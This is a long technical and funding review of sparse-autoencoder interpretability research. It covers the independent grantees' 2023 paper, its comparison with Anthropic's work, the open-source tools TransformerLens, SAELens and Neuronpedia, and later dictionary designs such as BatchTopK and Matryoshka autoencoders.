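For a maximum error of ε, the theorem puts the required width at Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde means that the formula leaves out powers of log m. The number of pairs grows as m², while the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. But the omitted factor is large, because the proof uses a width proportional to log⁸m/ε². With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features even before dividing by ε², ten times more than the obvious method needs. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their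 results hold only asymptotically, that is, for very large m.

The network needs to be wider if its inputs are themselves in superposition, because every feature it reads comes with a little interference from the others. The bound is then Õ(√m/ε²). In a calculation with many steps, the network must also stop these errors from growing at each step. Hänni and colleagues add a correcting layer after each calculating layer to shrink the interference. This doubles the number of layers and raises the required width to about m^(2/3), again leaving out logarithms. A network 1,000 neurons wide could therefore imitate a logical circuit about 31,600 features wide, provided that few of the features are present at any stage. This kind of correction should make a model insensitive to small changes in its activations. Heimersheim and Mendel found this insensitivity in GPT-2 small, which Hänni and colleagues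 regard as weak evidence that real models do something similar.

Later work has started to show how much of this could be improved. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* gave the first lower limits, showing that for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least about √m neurons. For a million features that is 1,000 neurons, while the m^(2/3) construction uses 10,000, so there may be room for a more efficient design. A post from Apollo Research extended the approach from single logical operations to whole small networks packed inside a larger one. The number that fit depends on their total number of parameters rather than neurons. Some of the post's mathematics was wrong, and a note from August 2025 links to a corrected version with much the same conclusion.

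Real networks may not work like this. The proofs assume that each feature is either present or absent, but many features in language models probably vary in strength. Hänni and colleagues were also unsure whether most real features are sparse, and they acknowledged that their view of neural networks could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

Hänni and colleagues proved that even an untrained network with random weights, if it is wide enough, makes it possible to read off whether any two features are present together. A researcher could therefore find a clear direction for "French and about law" in a model that never uses that combination. Likewise, a readable entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may describe something that the model's activations contain but its later layers do not use.

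## How did a stipend-funded group train sparse autoencoders in the same months as Anthropic?

Before the summer of 2023, Cunningham and Smith had published code that recovered known features from artificial data and seemed to find readable ones in a tiny transformer. They could not yet show that those features were easier to understand than single neurons. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they wrote that they wanted to use a language model to measure this. They expected to pay about 20 cents a query for hundreds of neurons or features from each method, and asked readers for a few thousand dollars. By September they had made the measurements and released a preprint with three co-authors. Anthropic published a much larger study of the same method on 4 October.

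### Five authors and their money

The group formed because Cunningham and Smith worked in public. They discussed their progress on EleutherAI's chat server and invited anyone to contribute. Robert Huben commented at length on a draft of their second replication post and drew the diagram that explained its diagonal lines. Lee Sharkey, who had left Conjecture by then, answered their questions about the original experiments. Huben, Sharkey and Aidan Ewart all became authors of the paper.

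The group's forum announcement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023), mentions four months of work by three main researchers. Cunningham handled the automated scoring and the MLP results, Ewart ran the experiments on a grammatical task, and Smith studied individual features and the links between them.

The paper's acknowledgements and the LTFF's payout report together show most of the personal support:

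| Author | Source of money | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith | LTFF stipends | $40,000 every six months | During the research |
| Hoagy Cunningham | MATS, funded by AI Safety Support | Not published | During the research |
| Robert Huben | Open Philanthropy grant | Not published | By the time of the paper |
| Logan Smith | LTFF | $40,000 | October 2023 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | LTFF | $35,923 | October 2023 |
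| Aidan Ewart | LTFF | $7,929 | October 2023 |
| Aidan Ewart | LTFF | $23,159 | March 2024 |

The LTFF's three October awards total $83,852, and all came after the September preprint. Cunningham's was partly for drafting "a paper by the end of the SERI MATS phase", so Cunningham probably applied before the preprint came out. Ewart's March 2024 grant was for different research, on training models to resist misuse.

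Zhang and colleagues write that the LTFF supported Smith and Cunningham for this work. The grants were for this subject, but Smith's is the only LTFF stipend known to have been running during the research. Four months of it comes to about $26,700. MATS and Open Philanthropy supported two of the other researchers, and the computing and OpenAI credits were donated.

### Scoring features with a language model

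Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. They ran the models over the Pile, a large public collection of text, and trained each dictionary on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU. The encoder and decoder shared one matrix (tied weights), so the same direction detected a feature and wrote it back, and the researchers didn't have to choose which of two directions represented the feature.

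Even a small dictionary has a thousand entries, too many for a few people to read carefully. The group therefore used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year for explaining single neurons:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web text. Record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show GPT-4 five of them, with the numbers. GPT-4 writes a short description of what activates the feature.
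3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones. GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the feature's score.

Suppose a feature's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 2, 10, 0 and 8, where the 2 is on a first name and the 10 and 8 are on surnames. Given the description "surnames", GPT-3.5 might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10, which scores about 0.98. Given the broader description "names", it might also predict 10 for the first name, and the score would fall to 0.81.

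Real scores were much lower. The first five features in the dictionary for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, an arbitrary sample, averaged about 0.31. A feature that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. A feature for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so predictions based on the description were worse than chance. A low score can mean that the feature has no single meaning, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-3.5 predicted badly from a good description.

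For comparison, the group ran the same procedure on 150 directions from each of several other methods: the axes of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are least like a bell curve. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the dictionary features scored far higher than directions from any other method. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they scored hardly better than the alternatives.

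Cunningham and colleagues offered two explanations for the decline in later layers. Sparse autoencoders may work less well there, or the scoring may be at fault. Features in late layers build on earlier ones and may be more complex. They may also be easiest to describe by the words they lead the model to predict, but GPT-4 saw only the text that activated them. The group cited a clearly meaningful last-layer feature for closing parentheses as a sign that the features there were sound. One hand-picked feature doesn't show what the average one is like, so the paper leaves the decline unexplained.

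Mixing high-activation fragments with random ones might have made prediction too easy, so the group rescored everything on random fragments alone. All the scores fell, but the dictionary features still scored higher than the others, especially in the early layers. The random-only scores are probably too low, because ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and a rare feature may never be strongly active in so few.

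The group also checked whether the encoder's threshold gave the autoencoder's features an unfair advantage. A PCA direction is active on half of all possible vectors, whereas a dictionary feature is active only beyond a cut-off. PCA and ICA scores changed little when the group limited both methods to the same number of active directions per token as the autoencoder.

Cunningham told a forum reader that the group had found no working GPU version of ICA, the strongest rival method, so they ran it on only about 4 million residual stream activations. More data probably would not have helped ICA much, because it cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions.

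Dictionaries with fewer entries than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. This is compatible with superposition, since a small dictionary may learn only the most common features. But the scores alone are not evidence that the model has more features than dimensions, so they support the method more directly than the theory of superposition.

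### Editing the model through its features

A feature can be readable and still have no effect on what the model does, so Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs by changing them and observing the output. They used the indirect object task, which earlier researchers had studied closely. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should predict "Bob".

The group ran Pythia-410M on a second version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob and saved the strength of every dictionary feature at one layer. It then ran the original sentence and, at the same layer, moved a chosen set of features to their saved strengths:

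x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here x is the residual stream vector for the original sentence, cⱼ is the strength of feature j on that sentence, c̄ⱼ is its strength on the Vanessa sentence, and fⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only the chosen features. If a few features represent the name, changing them should make the model answer as though it had read about Vanessa. The group measured the remaining difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when they match. They used an existing circuit-finding algorithm to rank the features by their average effect over 50 examples.

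At layer 11 of the model's 24, bringing the predictions equally close to the target took fewer dictionary features than PCA components, and a smaller total change to the activations. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity rather than from using an autoencoder.

PCA still did better at changing the answer completely, because changing every PCA component reproduces the Vanessa activations exactly. Changing every autoencoder feature gives the rebuilt vector for the Vanessa sentence plus the error left over from rebuilding the Bob sentence, so the KL divergence never reaches zero. A stronger sparsity penalty makes that error larger and raises the minimum KL divergence.

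The group had not trained the dictionaries with this task in mind, so it expected similar results on other tasks, but it had not tested that.

Smith's case studies looked more closely at individual features, including one that responds almost only to apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected, since "s" follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words such as "let's". Two other features respond to apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The group found the first feature by checking which features were most active on the apostrophe in a test sentence. It ranked third, after one for a quirk of the residual stream and one for names such as O'Brien. It is a good example of a clear feature, but the group chose it for its clarity.

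The group traced a circuit back from the closing-parenthesis feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M. This feature's direction corresponds closely to the tokens for various forms of closing parenthesis. To find out what activates it, they took 20 passages on which its activation was at least half its maximum. They removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, reran the model and recorded how far the parenthesis feature's activation fell. They then did the same for the features that had mattered most, working back through the layers. The result is a tree of features for things that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and certain phrases.

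This gave researchers a way to trace a computation through features instead of neurons or attention heads, and every step except labeling was automatic. The tree covers only strong activations because the group sampled no passages with activations below half the maximum. An attempt to find the links from the model's weights alone, without running any text, produced no meaningful results.

### What the dictionaries missed

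The clearest measure of the paper's limits is how much worse the model performs when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its own activations. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity on the Pile from 25 to 40, a large increase for a change to one layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The rise adds ln(40/25), or about 0.47 nats, to the loss per token, which lowers the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 4 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

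The forum announcement has a section headed "Did We Find All the Features?", which begins "No." The group also reported a better preliminary result on another model, GPT-2 small, where it trained the dictionary partly to preserve the model's predictions instead of only its activations. Perplexity rose by only 2.6, with about 60 features active on each token.

The announcement suggests that people with more skill in mathematics or machine learning might be able to close the remaining gap, or that the gap might exist because some features don't correspond to single directions. It also warns that the work of closing the gap could be endless. If every additional 1,000 features halved the remaining error, 10,000 more would leave about a thousandth of it, and no number of features would remove it completely.

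Training on the MLPs was harder. In the residual stream, the group could make a dictionary at least four times as large as the number of dimensions before features began to die. In the MLPs beyond the early layers, many features died even without a sparsity penalty. Cunningham and colleagues thought this happened because the MLP's nonlinear function leaves much of the activation space unused, so a feature can easily end up pointing somewhere that no input reaches. They planned to restart dead features during training but had not done it yet. This was a serious gap, because the MLPs do much of a transformer's computation and superposition in neurons had prompted the research.

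The first version also covered little earlier research. A reader of the announcement pointed out that most of the citations in its introduction were to other AI safety teams. The reader also listed seven academic papers on sparsity in neural networks. Cunningham replied that he had searched the literature, though only for methods that decompose the activations of an existing model, and promised to add more background. The October version has a related work section that cites three of the seven papers.

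### Anthropic's paper

Each group knew the other's starting point. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had replicated Conjecture's experiment and commented on a draft of its interim report. He then became first author of Anthropic's 24-author paper. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites the grantees' preprint as the culmination of independent work on the approach.

Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) describes the differences between the two papers. Huben had not asked Anthropic to check the comparison and warned that it might contain mistakes. The table adds a few details from the papers.

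| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP |
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Their own one-layer model |
| Parameters, excluding token embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Text used to train the model | 300 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Dictionary size | Mostly 2 times the dimension | 1 to 256 times, mainly 8 times |
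| Activations used to train a dictionary | About 10 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
| Dead features | No treatment | Resampled during training |
| Models for automated scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |

The grantees studied far larger models, but Anthropic trained its dictionaries on about 800 times as much data. Bricken and colleagues reported that more data made the features subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret. They chose a one-layer model partly because it probably has fewer features to find and partly because each feature's nearly direct effect on the output is easy to analyse. They acknowledged that results from such a simple model were less likely to carry over to larger ones.

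Anthropic used resampling to address dead features, the problem that the grantees had failed to solve in the MLPs. Its researchers periodically found features that had been inactive for many training steps and reset each one's encoder weights to match an activation vector that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly, so that the feature could help represent it.

The two groups also disagreed about tied weights, and the grantees disagreed among themselves. Huben liked tied weights because they make it easy to remove a feature cleanly. If a feature has strength 5 along direction X, then with tied weights, subtracting 5X from the activation vector also removes 5X from the reconstruction, so the two still match except for interference from other features. Without them, the decoder may write the feature along a different direction Y, so the activation loses 5X but the reconstruction loses 5Y,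 which creates a new error.

Ewart saw an advantage in separate matrices. If features A and B never occur together but their directions overlap by 0.5, an encoder that reads along A gives 0.5 when only B is present. An encoder that reads along A − 0.5B gives 0 when only B is present and 0.75 when only A is. Huben agreed that the choice should depend on which version gave more interpretable features, but thought the available measures were too crude to tell.

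Anthropic's paper had much stronger evidence about individual features. For one that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula that estimates how likely a token is to come from Arabic text, and compared its output with the feature's activation over 40 million tokens. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those with activations above 5. The correlation between the feature and the formula was only 0.74, partly because other features handled some of the Arabic text.

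They then tested the feature's effects. Removing it made Arabic tokens less likely, and fixing it at its maximum made the model write Arabic script after a list of numbers. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of languages. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found an Arabic feature in it whose activations had a 0.91 correlation with the original's. The grantees had no evidence that their features would reappear in another model.

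Anthropic's team acknowledged that it chose this feature and three others for detailed study because they were easy to analyse. It tested this feature more than the grantees had tested the apostrophe feature. The grantees had shown what activated theirs and what happened when they removed it, but had not measured how often it failed to activate when it should have.

Anthropic could also afford to test the obvious alternative, training a model without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, never occur together and each make a different next token certain. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest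 of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This result was a strong reason to use a dictionary on a finished model rather than redesign the model, and establishing it was well beyond the grantees' budget.

The grantees had some evidence that Anthropic lacked. They traced features from one layer to the next, which Anthropic could not do with its one-layer model, and counted how many features had to change to alter a particular answer.

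### The dispute over credit

In the LTFF's payout report, its main author, Linchuan Zhang, discussed what the grants had achieved and wrote that work on sparse autoencoders by both the independent researchers and Anthropic represented "some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023". A senior figure in AI safety read this passage in a private draft and objected that only Anthropic's paper offered enough evidence to build on. Zhang and colleagues published the objection without naming the critic. When a reader asked whether the critic worked for Anthropic, Zhang replied that they did not.

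Zhang was describing the fund's own grantees and so had an incentive to be generous. The critic's case is easier to test because it depends on what the papers contain and what other researchers did next.

The evidence largely supports the critic. The grantees scored each feature on 640 tokens, and replacing one layer made the model's predictions much worse. Their method lost its advantage over ICA in the later layers and failed in most of the MLPs. A cautious researcher in October 2023 might reasonably have waited for something better, which the Anthropic paper supplied, along with advice on training.

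Other researchers' responses support the same conclusion. A reviewer on the LessWrong page for *Towards Monosemanticity* credits Anthropic's paper "in substantial part" for the field's adoption of sparse autoencoders. The reviewer mentions its preliminary evidence that the technique worked, its practical advice, and concepts such as feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Nanda's trainees in early 2024 had a reading group on the paper, and Bloom used an Anthropic technique for reviving dead features.

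The critic's argument is weaker if "enough evidence" means proof that the features are real, which Anthropic's team did not claim to have. In an update in Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes its interpretability research, the team reported finding interpretable features but no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found all of them. Bricken and colleagues also spent a long time looking for a single number that would show whether a dictionary was good. They found none that satisfied them and relied partly on reading the features themselves.

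Much larger dictionaries did not settle the matter either. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Huben took 22 safety-related features from the dictionary with 1 million entries and found recognisable counterparts for only 7 in the dictionary with 34 million. Huben also argued that naming features after their strongest activations, as the team had done, could mislead. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge, and Huben estimated that fewer than a tenth of its activations were strong enough to fit the name. Both objections also apply to the grantees' paper, whose parenthesis circuit rested on strong activations.

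The same review offers some support for Zhang. Apart from a much larger dictionary, at least 30 times the size of the residual stream by Huben's estimate, the 2024 autoencoder was almost identical in design to those both teams had used eight months earlier. It kept Anthropic's separate matrices but was trained on the residual stream, where the grantees had done most of their work, instead of the MLP. This doesn't show that Anthropic followed the grantees, since the residual stream is an obvious place to look, but Cunningham had by then joined Anthropic and was a co-author.

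It is less clear that the grants led to the method being developed sooner. Anthropic had been working on dictionaries since at least the end of 2022 and would very likely have published in October 2023 without them. A commenter on Huben's comparison took the near-simultaneous papers as a sign that several teams were pursuing the same easy discoveries and that no single team was essential. Huben preferred to see the coincidence as a form of replication, and wrote that both teams seemed pleasantly surprised by it.

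Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that others had found interpretable features in models with several layers, presumably referring to the grantees' replication. This made them more confident that their one-layer results would carry over to larger models, for which their own paper had no results.

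## What tools and dictionary methods have grantees produced since?

At the end of 2023, most people who wanted to study a language model with sparse autoencoders had to train their own. Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* came with two trained autoencoders, but they were for a model with only one layer. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom publicly released twelve for GPT-2 small, a model that interpretability researchers already knew well. Each decomposes the residual stream at a different layer.

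### Reading Bloom's figures

Each of Bloom's dictionaries has 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Half of the set looks like this:

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Features that are not dead | Loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
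| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

The easiest figure to interpret is GPT-2's loss when the reconstruction replaces its own activations at one layer. The intact model's loss was 3.3, a perplexity of about 27. The replacement hardly changed the loss at layer 0, but at layer 11, the worst of the twelve, it raised the loss by 0.27 and the perplexity to about 36. Cunningham and colleagues had raised the loss by about 0.47 at one layer of Pythia-70M, though the two models differ too much for a close comparison. Bloom's figures hold only for passages of up to 128 tokens, the length he trained on.

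Variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, is a weaker guide. It rises from layer 10 to layer 11 while the loss gets worse, and it falls from layer 3 to layer 4 while the loss improves. A reconstruction can be close to the original on average and still miss the part that later layers use.

Part of the rise in L0 from 12 to 71 comes from the training settings rather than from GPT-2 itself. Activation vectors get longer in later layers. If the vectors double in length, the squared error in the loss quadruples while the sparsity penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half as much weight relative to the error. Bloom used the same penalty coefficient for every layer, so training favored sparsity less in the later layers, as Georg Lang pointed out to him.

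Nearly all the dead features, meaning those that never activated, are in the early layers, including about 4,900 at layer 0. Bloom credited ghost gradients for the low numbers in other layers until a reader found a bug in his code.

None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the features. To judge that, Bloom looked at how often each feature was active. Features active on more than about one token in 100 mostly made no sense to him but greatly improved the reconstruction, so a dictionary full of them could have excellent statistics and still be useless. He wanted most features to be active between once in 1,000 tokens and once in 100,000. He highlighted several features, including one that makes the first names of presidents more likely and one that is active on short passages of thanks or apology. He picked these examples by hand and had not analysed the dictionaries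 extensively.

### TransformerLens

Studying a model this way requires software that exposes its activations, and much of the field uses TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created. It loads an open language model and lets a researcher record or change the activations at named points while the model runs. Many newcomers learn interpretability with it through the ARENA course, and Callum McDougall called the library invaluable to the course's creation.

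Until recently, the library's maintainers had to rewrite every new kind of model in the library's own code. Researchers could then run the same experiment on many models, but support for new models lagged and the rewritten versions could contain errors. Bryce Meyer, who had received $50,000 from the LTFF, set out to replace the rewriting with a bridge that would run the model's original code from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. A short adapter would match the model's parts to standard names.

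In the 2025 Manifund proposal *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, Meyer asked for $10,000 to keep working on the library for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal was $30,000, to cover the rest of the year. The $5,000 a month he requested for himself was less than Logan Smith's stipend. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid the $13,000. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit, though he did not stand to gain financially. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

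A commenter on the grant page, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta's researchers, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. By that measure the grant was cheap, at $26 per repository.

Meyer did not finish the release. Larson (2026), a software engineer who had worked with Meyer on other projects, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that Meyer needed to step back and that Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. The announcement doesn't explain why, so it is unclear whether money played a part. Version 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 and supports 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models. Version 2.0 began with roughly two dozen model families. Larson is also building a tool that has Claude draft the adapters.

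TransformerLens used to adjust a model's weights when loading it, which left its predictions unchanged but made its internals tidier. Version 3.0 does this only if the user asks, so an older dictionary trained on activations from an adjusted model may fit the unadjusted one badly.

### SAELens, Neuronpedia and the step to an organisation

Bloom's training code grew into SAELens, which trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that others have published. According to Decode Research's *SAELens*, users can load one in a few lines of code and apply it to activations from any PyTorch model. The documentation credits Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. One tutorial shows how to train autoencoders on synthetic data, the kind of experiment that Conjecture ran in 2022 and Cunningham and Smith replicated.

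The dictionary in the documentation's loading example comes from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind trained on its own open models. Before its release, McGrath asked Manifund for $10,000 for computing in *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*. He planned to find the best training recipe and train dictionaries with Bloom on steadily larger models. The project raised $4,025, including $4,000 from Nanda. Nanda thought a careful comparison of training methods would be very useful, but he did not give more, partly because his team at Google DeepMind hoped to release its own dictionaries. McGrath, who had worked at DeepMind, took no pay.

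Neuronpedia, the third tool, is a website for looking up features. Each feature's page shows the text that activates it most and an automatically written description. Users can test the feature on their own text, or turn it up and see how the model's writing changes. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, began it in the summer of 2023 as a game in which players competed to explain the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

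Austin Chen of Manifund gave the first money, $2,500 for work he thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Chen admired the website but had little idea whether the game would help AI safety. Lin says in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that all earlier funding had run out by 9 February 2024 and that he was covering the costs himself while working more than 70 hours a week.

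Lin sought $250,000 to fund Neuronpedia for a year. He budgeted $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs, similar to an LTFF stipend, $6,000 to $8,000 a month for servers and contractors, and about $90,000 a year for taxes. An ordinary stipend would have paid for either Lin or the website, but not both. He had just applied to the LTFF, which then funded Neuronpedia. Lin also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, AISTOF and OpenAI's Superalignment team for important contributions.

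Bloom and Lin uploaded the GPT-2 dictionaries to the site, creating about 295,000 feature pages. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game after Bloom advised him to concentrate on researchers. When Lin released the code in March 2025, the site held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and 50 million explanations.

Lin and Bloom, who had each started with a small grant, brought Neuronpedia and SAELens together under Decode Research. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lists Decode as the site's operator and Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor, which means Ashgro receives donations and handles administration for it. In an application for a follow-up project, Matthew Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Bloom state that projects associated with Bloom had raised more than $500,000 in 12 months through Decode and Neuronpedia. They asked for $3,000 a month each for Clarke and Bhatnagar,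 whom Bloom would supervise for an hour or two a week.

Decode still depended on a few individuals. After Tigges, its main researcher, left, Nanda asked Chanin to apply for money to take over some of the work. According to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, he did so because he thought the group needed someone with a research background, though he rated Lin highly as an engineer, and because he had liked Chanin's paper on feature absorption. The grant was $6,800.

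It is hard to say how many people use these tools. Decode Research's GitHub page showed about 1,000 stars and 196 forks (copies that other people made to modify) for SAELens in late 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 794 stars and 98 forks for Neuronpedia in April 2026. A star is only a bookmark, and most of Neuronpedia's users visit the website without using the code. Ali's count of dependent repositories is better evidence, but it covers only TransformerLens and dates from 2025.

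### Letting the number of features vary

Besides understating every feature's strength, the L1 penalty in the 2023 autoencoders makes it hard to get a particular L0, because a researcher has to retrain with different coefficients until one comes close. TopK autoencoders, which OpenAI researchers applied to language models in 2024, remove the penalty and instead keep the k strongest features on each token, setting the rest to zero. But every token then gets exactly k features, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument.

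Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the limit from the token to the batch, the group of activation vectors that the autoencoder processes together in one training step. For a batch of n vectors, BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest activations wherever they occur. Suppose a batch has three tokens and k is 2, so that six activations survive:

| Token | Activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
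|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0.4, 0.3 | 5, 0.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 3.5, 2.5, 0.6 | 3.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 2.5 |

Both methods average two features per token. BatchTopK drops a weak activation of 0.4 on the first token to keep a much stronger one on the second. The weakness of this rule is that a token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest activation kept. If the smallest activations kept in two batches were 2 and 1.6, the threshold would be 1.8.

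They tested the method on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a larger open model from Google, training each autoencoder on a billion tokens. With an average of 32 active features per token, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than TopK and better preserved the predictions of both models. On GPT-2 it also beat JumpReLU, a Google DeepMind design that learns a separate threshold for each feature. On Gemma, BatchTopK still reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest setting, 16 features per token. Because predictions are closer to what researchers care about, the two methods seem about equal, with BatchTopK easier to set up.

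One trained autoencoder varied the number of active features from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The tokens with one active feature were mostly the marker that opens a text, which carries almost no information. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the features, but expected them to be about as readable as TopK's because the designs are so similar.

Bart Bussmann, the grantee whose path can be traced furthest here, received a $9,057 stipend from the LTFF in June 2023. The BatchTopK paper lists Bussmann as "Independent" and credits MATS with facilitating the work and AI Safety Support with funding Bussmann and Patrick Leask. Leask was in Durham University's computer science department and Nanda, the mentor, was at an industry laboratory, so only Bussmann clearly fits the definition of an independent researcher. The paper appeared as a poster at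 a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and Bussmann put the code online.

### Absorption and nested dictionaries

A larger dictionary should describe a model in more detail, but feature splitting can make it lose concepts that a smaller one had. For example, separate features for full stops, commas and question marks may replace a single feature for punctuation marks. Each new feature is easy to understand, but the dictionary no longer has the general concept of punctuation, which the model may well use.

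In absorption, which is harder to notice, the general feature survives but stops responding to particular cases that a more specific feature has taken over. For example, a feature may be active on every word beginning with E except "Elephant". The term comes from *A Is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Bloom and four others, which ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists under NeurIPS 2025. Bloom mentored the project at LASR Labs, a research training programme. He and Watkins had earlier studied how GPT-J stores the letters of a word.

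The cause is the pressure for sparsity itself. Let p be the direction for "begins with E" and c the direction for "Elephant", at right angles to each other and both of length one. The model's activation is p for an ordinary E word and p + c for "Elephant". An autoencoder could learn p and c as its two features:

- For "Elephant", both features are active at strength 1, a total strength of 2.

Or it could learn p and a combined direction, (p + c)/√2:

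- For "Elephant", only the combined feature is active, at strength √2, or about 1.41.

Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second uses one feature instead of two and has a smaller penalty. It requires only that the "E words" feature not activate on "Elephant". An encoder with direction p − c achieves this, because its dot product with p is 1 and its dot product with p + c is 0. Training therefore favours an "E words" feature that misses "Elephant". A researcher who looked at the feature's strongest examples would see only words beginning with E and would have no reason to suspect the gap.

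The gap matters for safety uses because someone monitoring a feature for dangerous requests could miss the kinds of request that are common enough to have their own feature.

Bussmann's next method was a response to this problem. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like the Russian dolls of the name. The first 1,000 features, for instance, might have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000. The loss adds up the errors of every nested reconstruction:

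L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖² + (a term for dead features)

Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary and x̂ₙ uses the full one. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the example contains only the "E words" feature. If that feature has a hole, the small dictionary reconstructs "Elephant" as zero, with a squared error of ‖p + c‖² = 2. If the feature stays active, the reconstruction is p and the error is ‖c‖² = 1. The full dictionary reconstructs "Elephant" perfectly in both cases, so the extra term favours the version without the hole. Early features have to be general to be useful on their own, and later ones can add detail.

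Bussmann and Noa Nabeshima are joint first authors, in an order decided by a coin toss. The other authors are Adam Karvonen and Nanda. Nabeshima had posted a version of the idea on LessWrong in December 2024. The paper tests two variants, one that fixes the nested sizes before training and one that draws them at random for every batch. The title page lists no affiliations, and it is unclear who paid for Nabeshima's work.

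The first test used artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which a "child" feature appears only when its "parent" does. An ordinary autoencoder with the right number of features learned parent features that did not activate when one of their children was present. The nested version learned directions close to the true ones, and its parent features stayed active when their children appeared.

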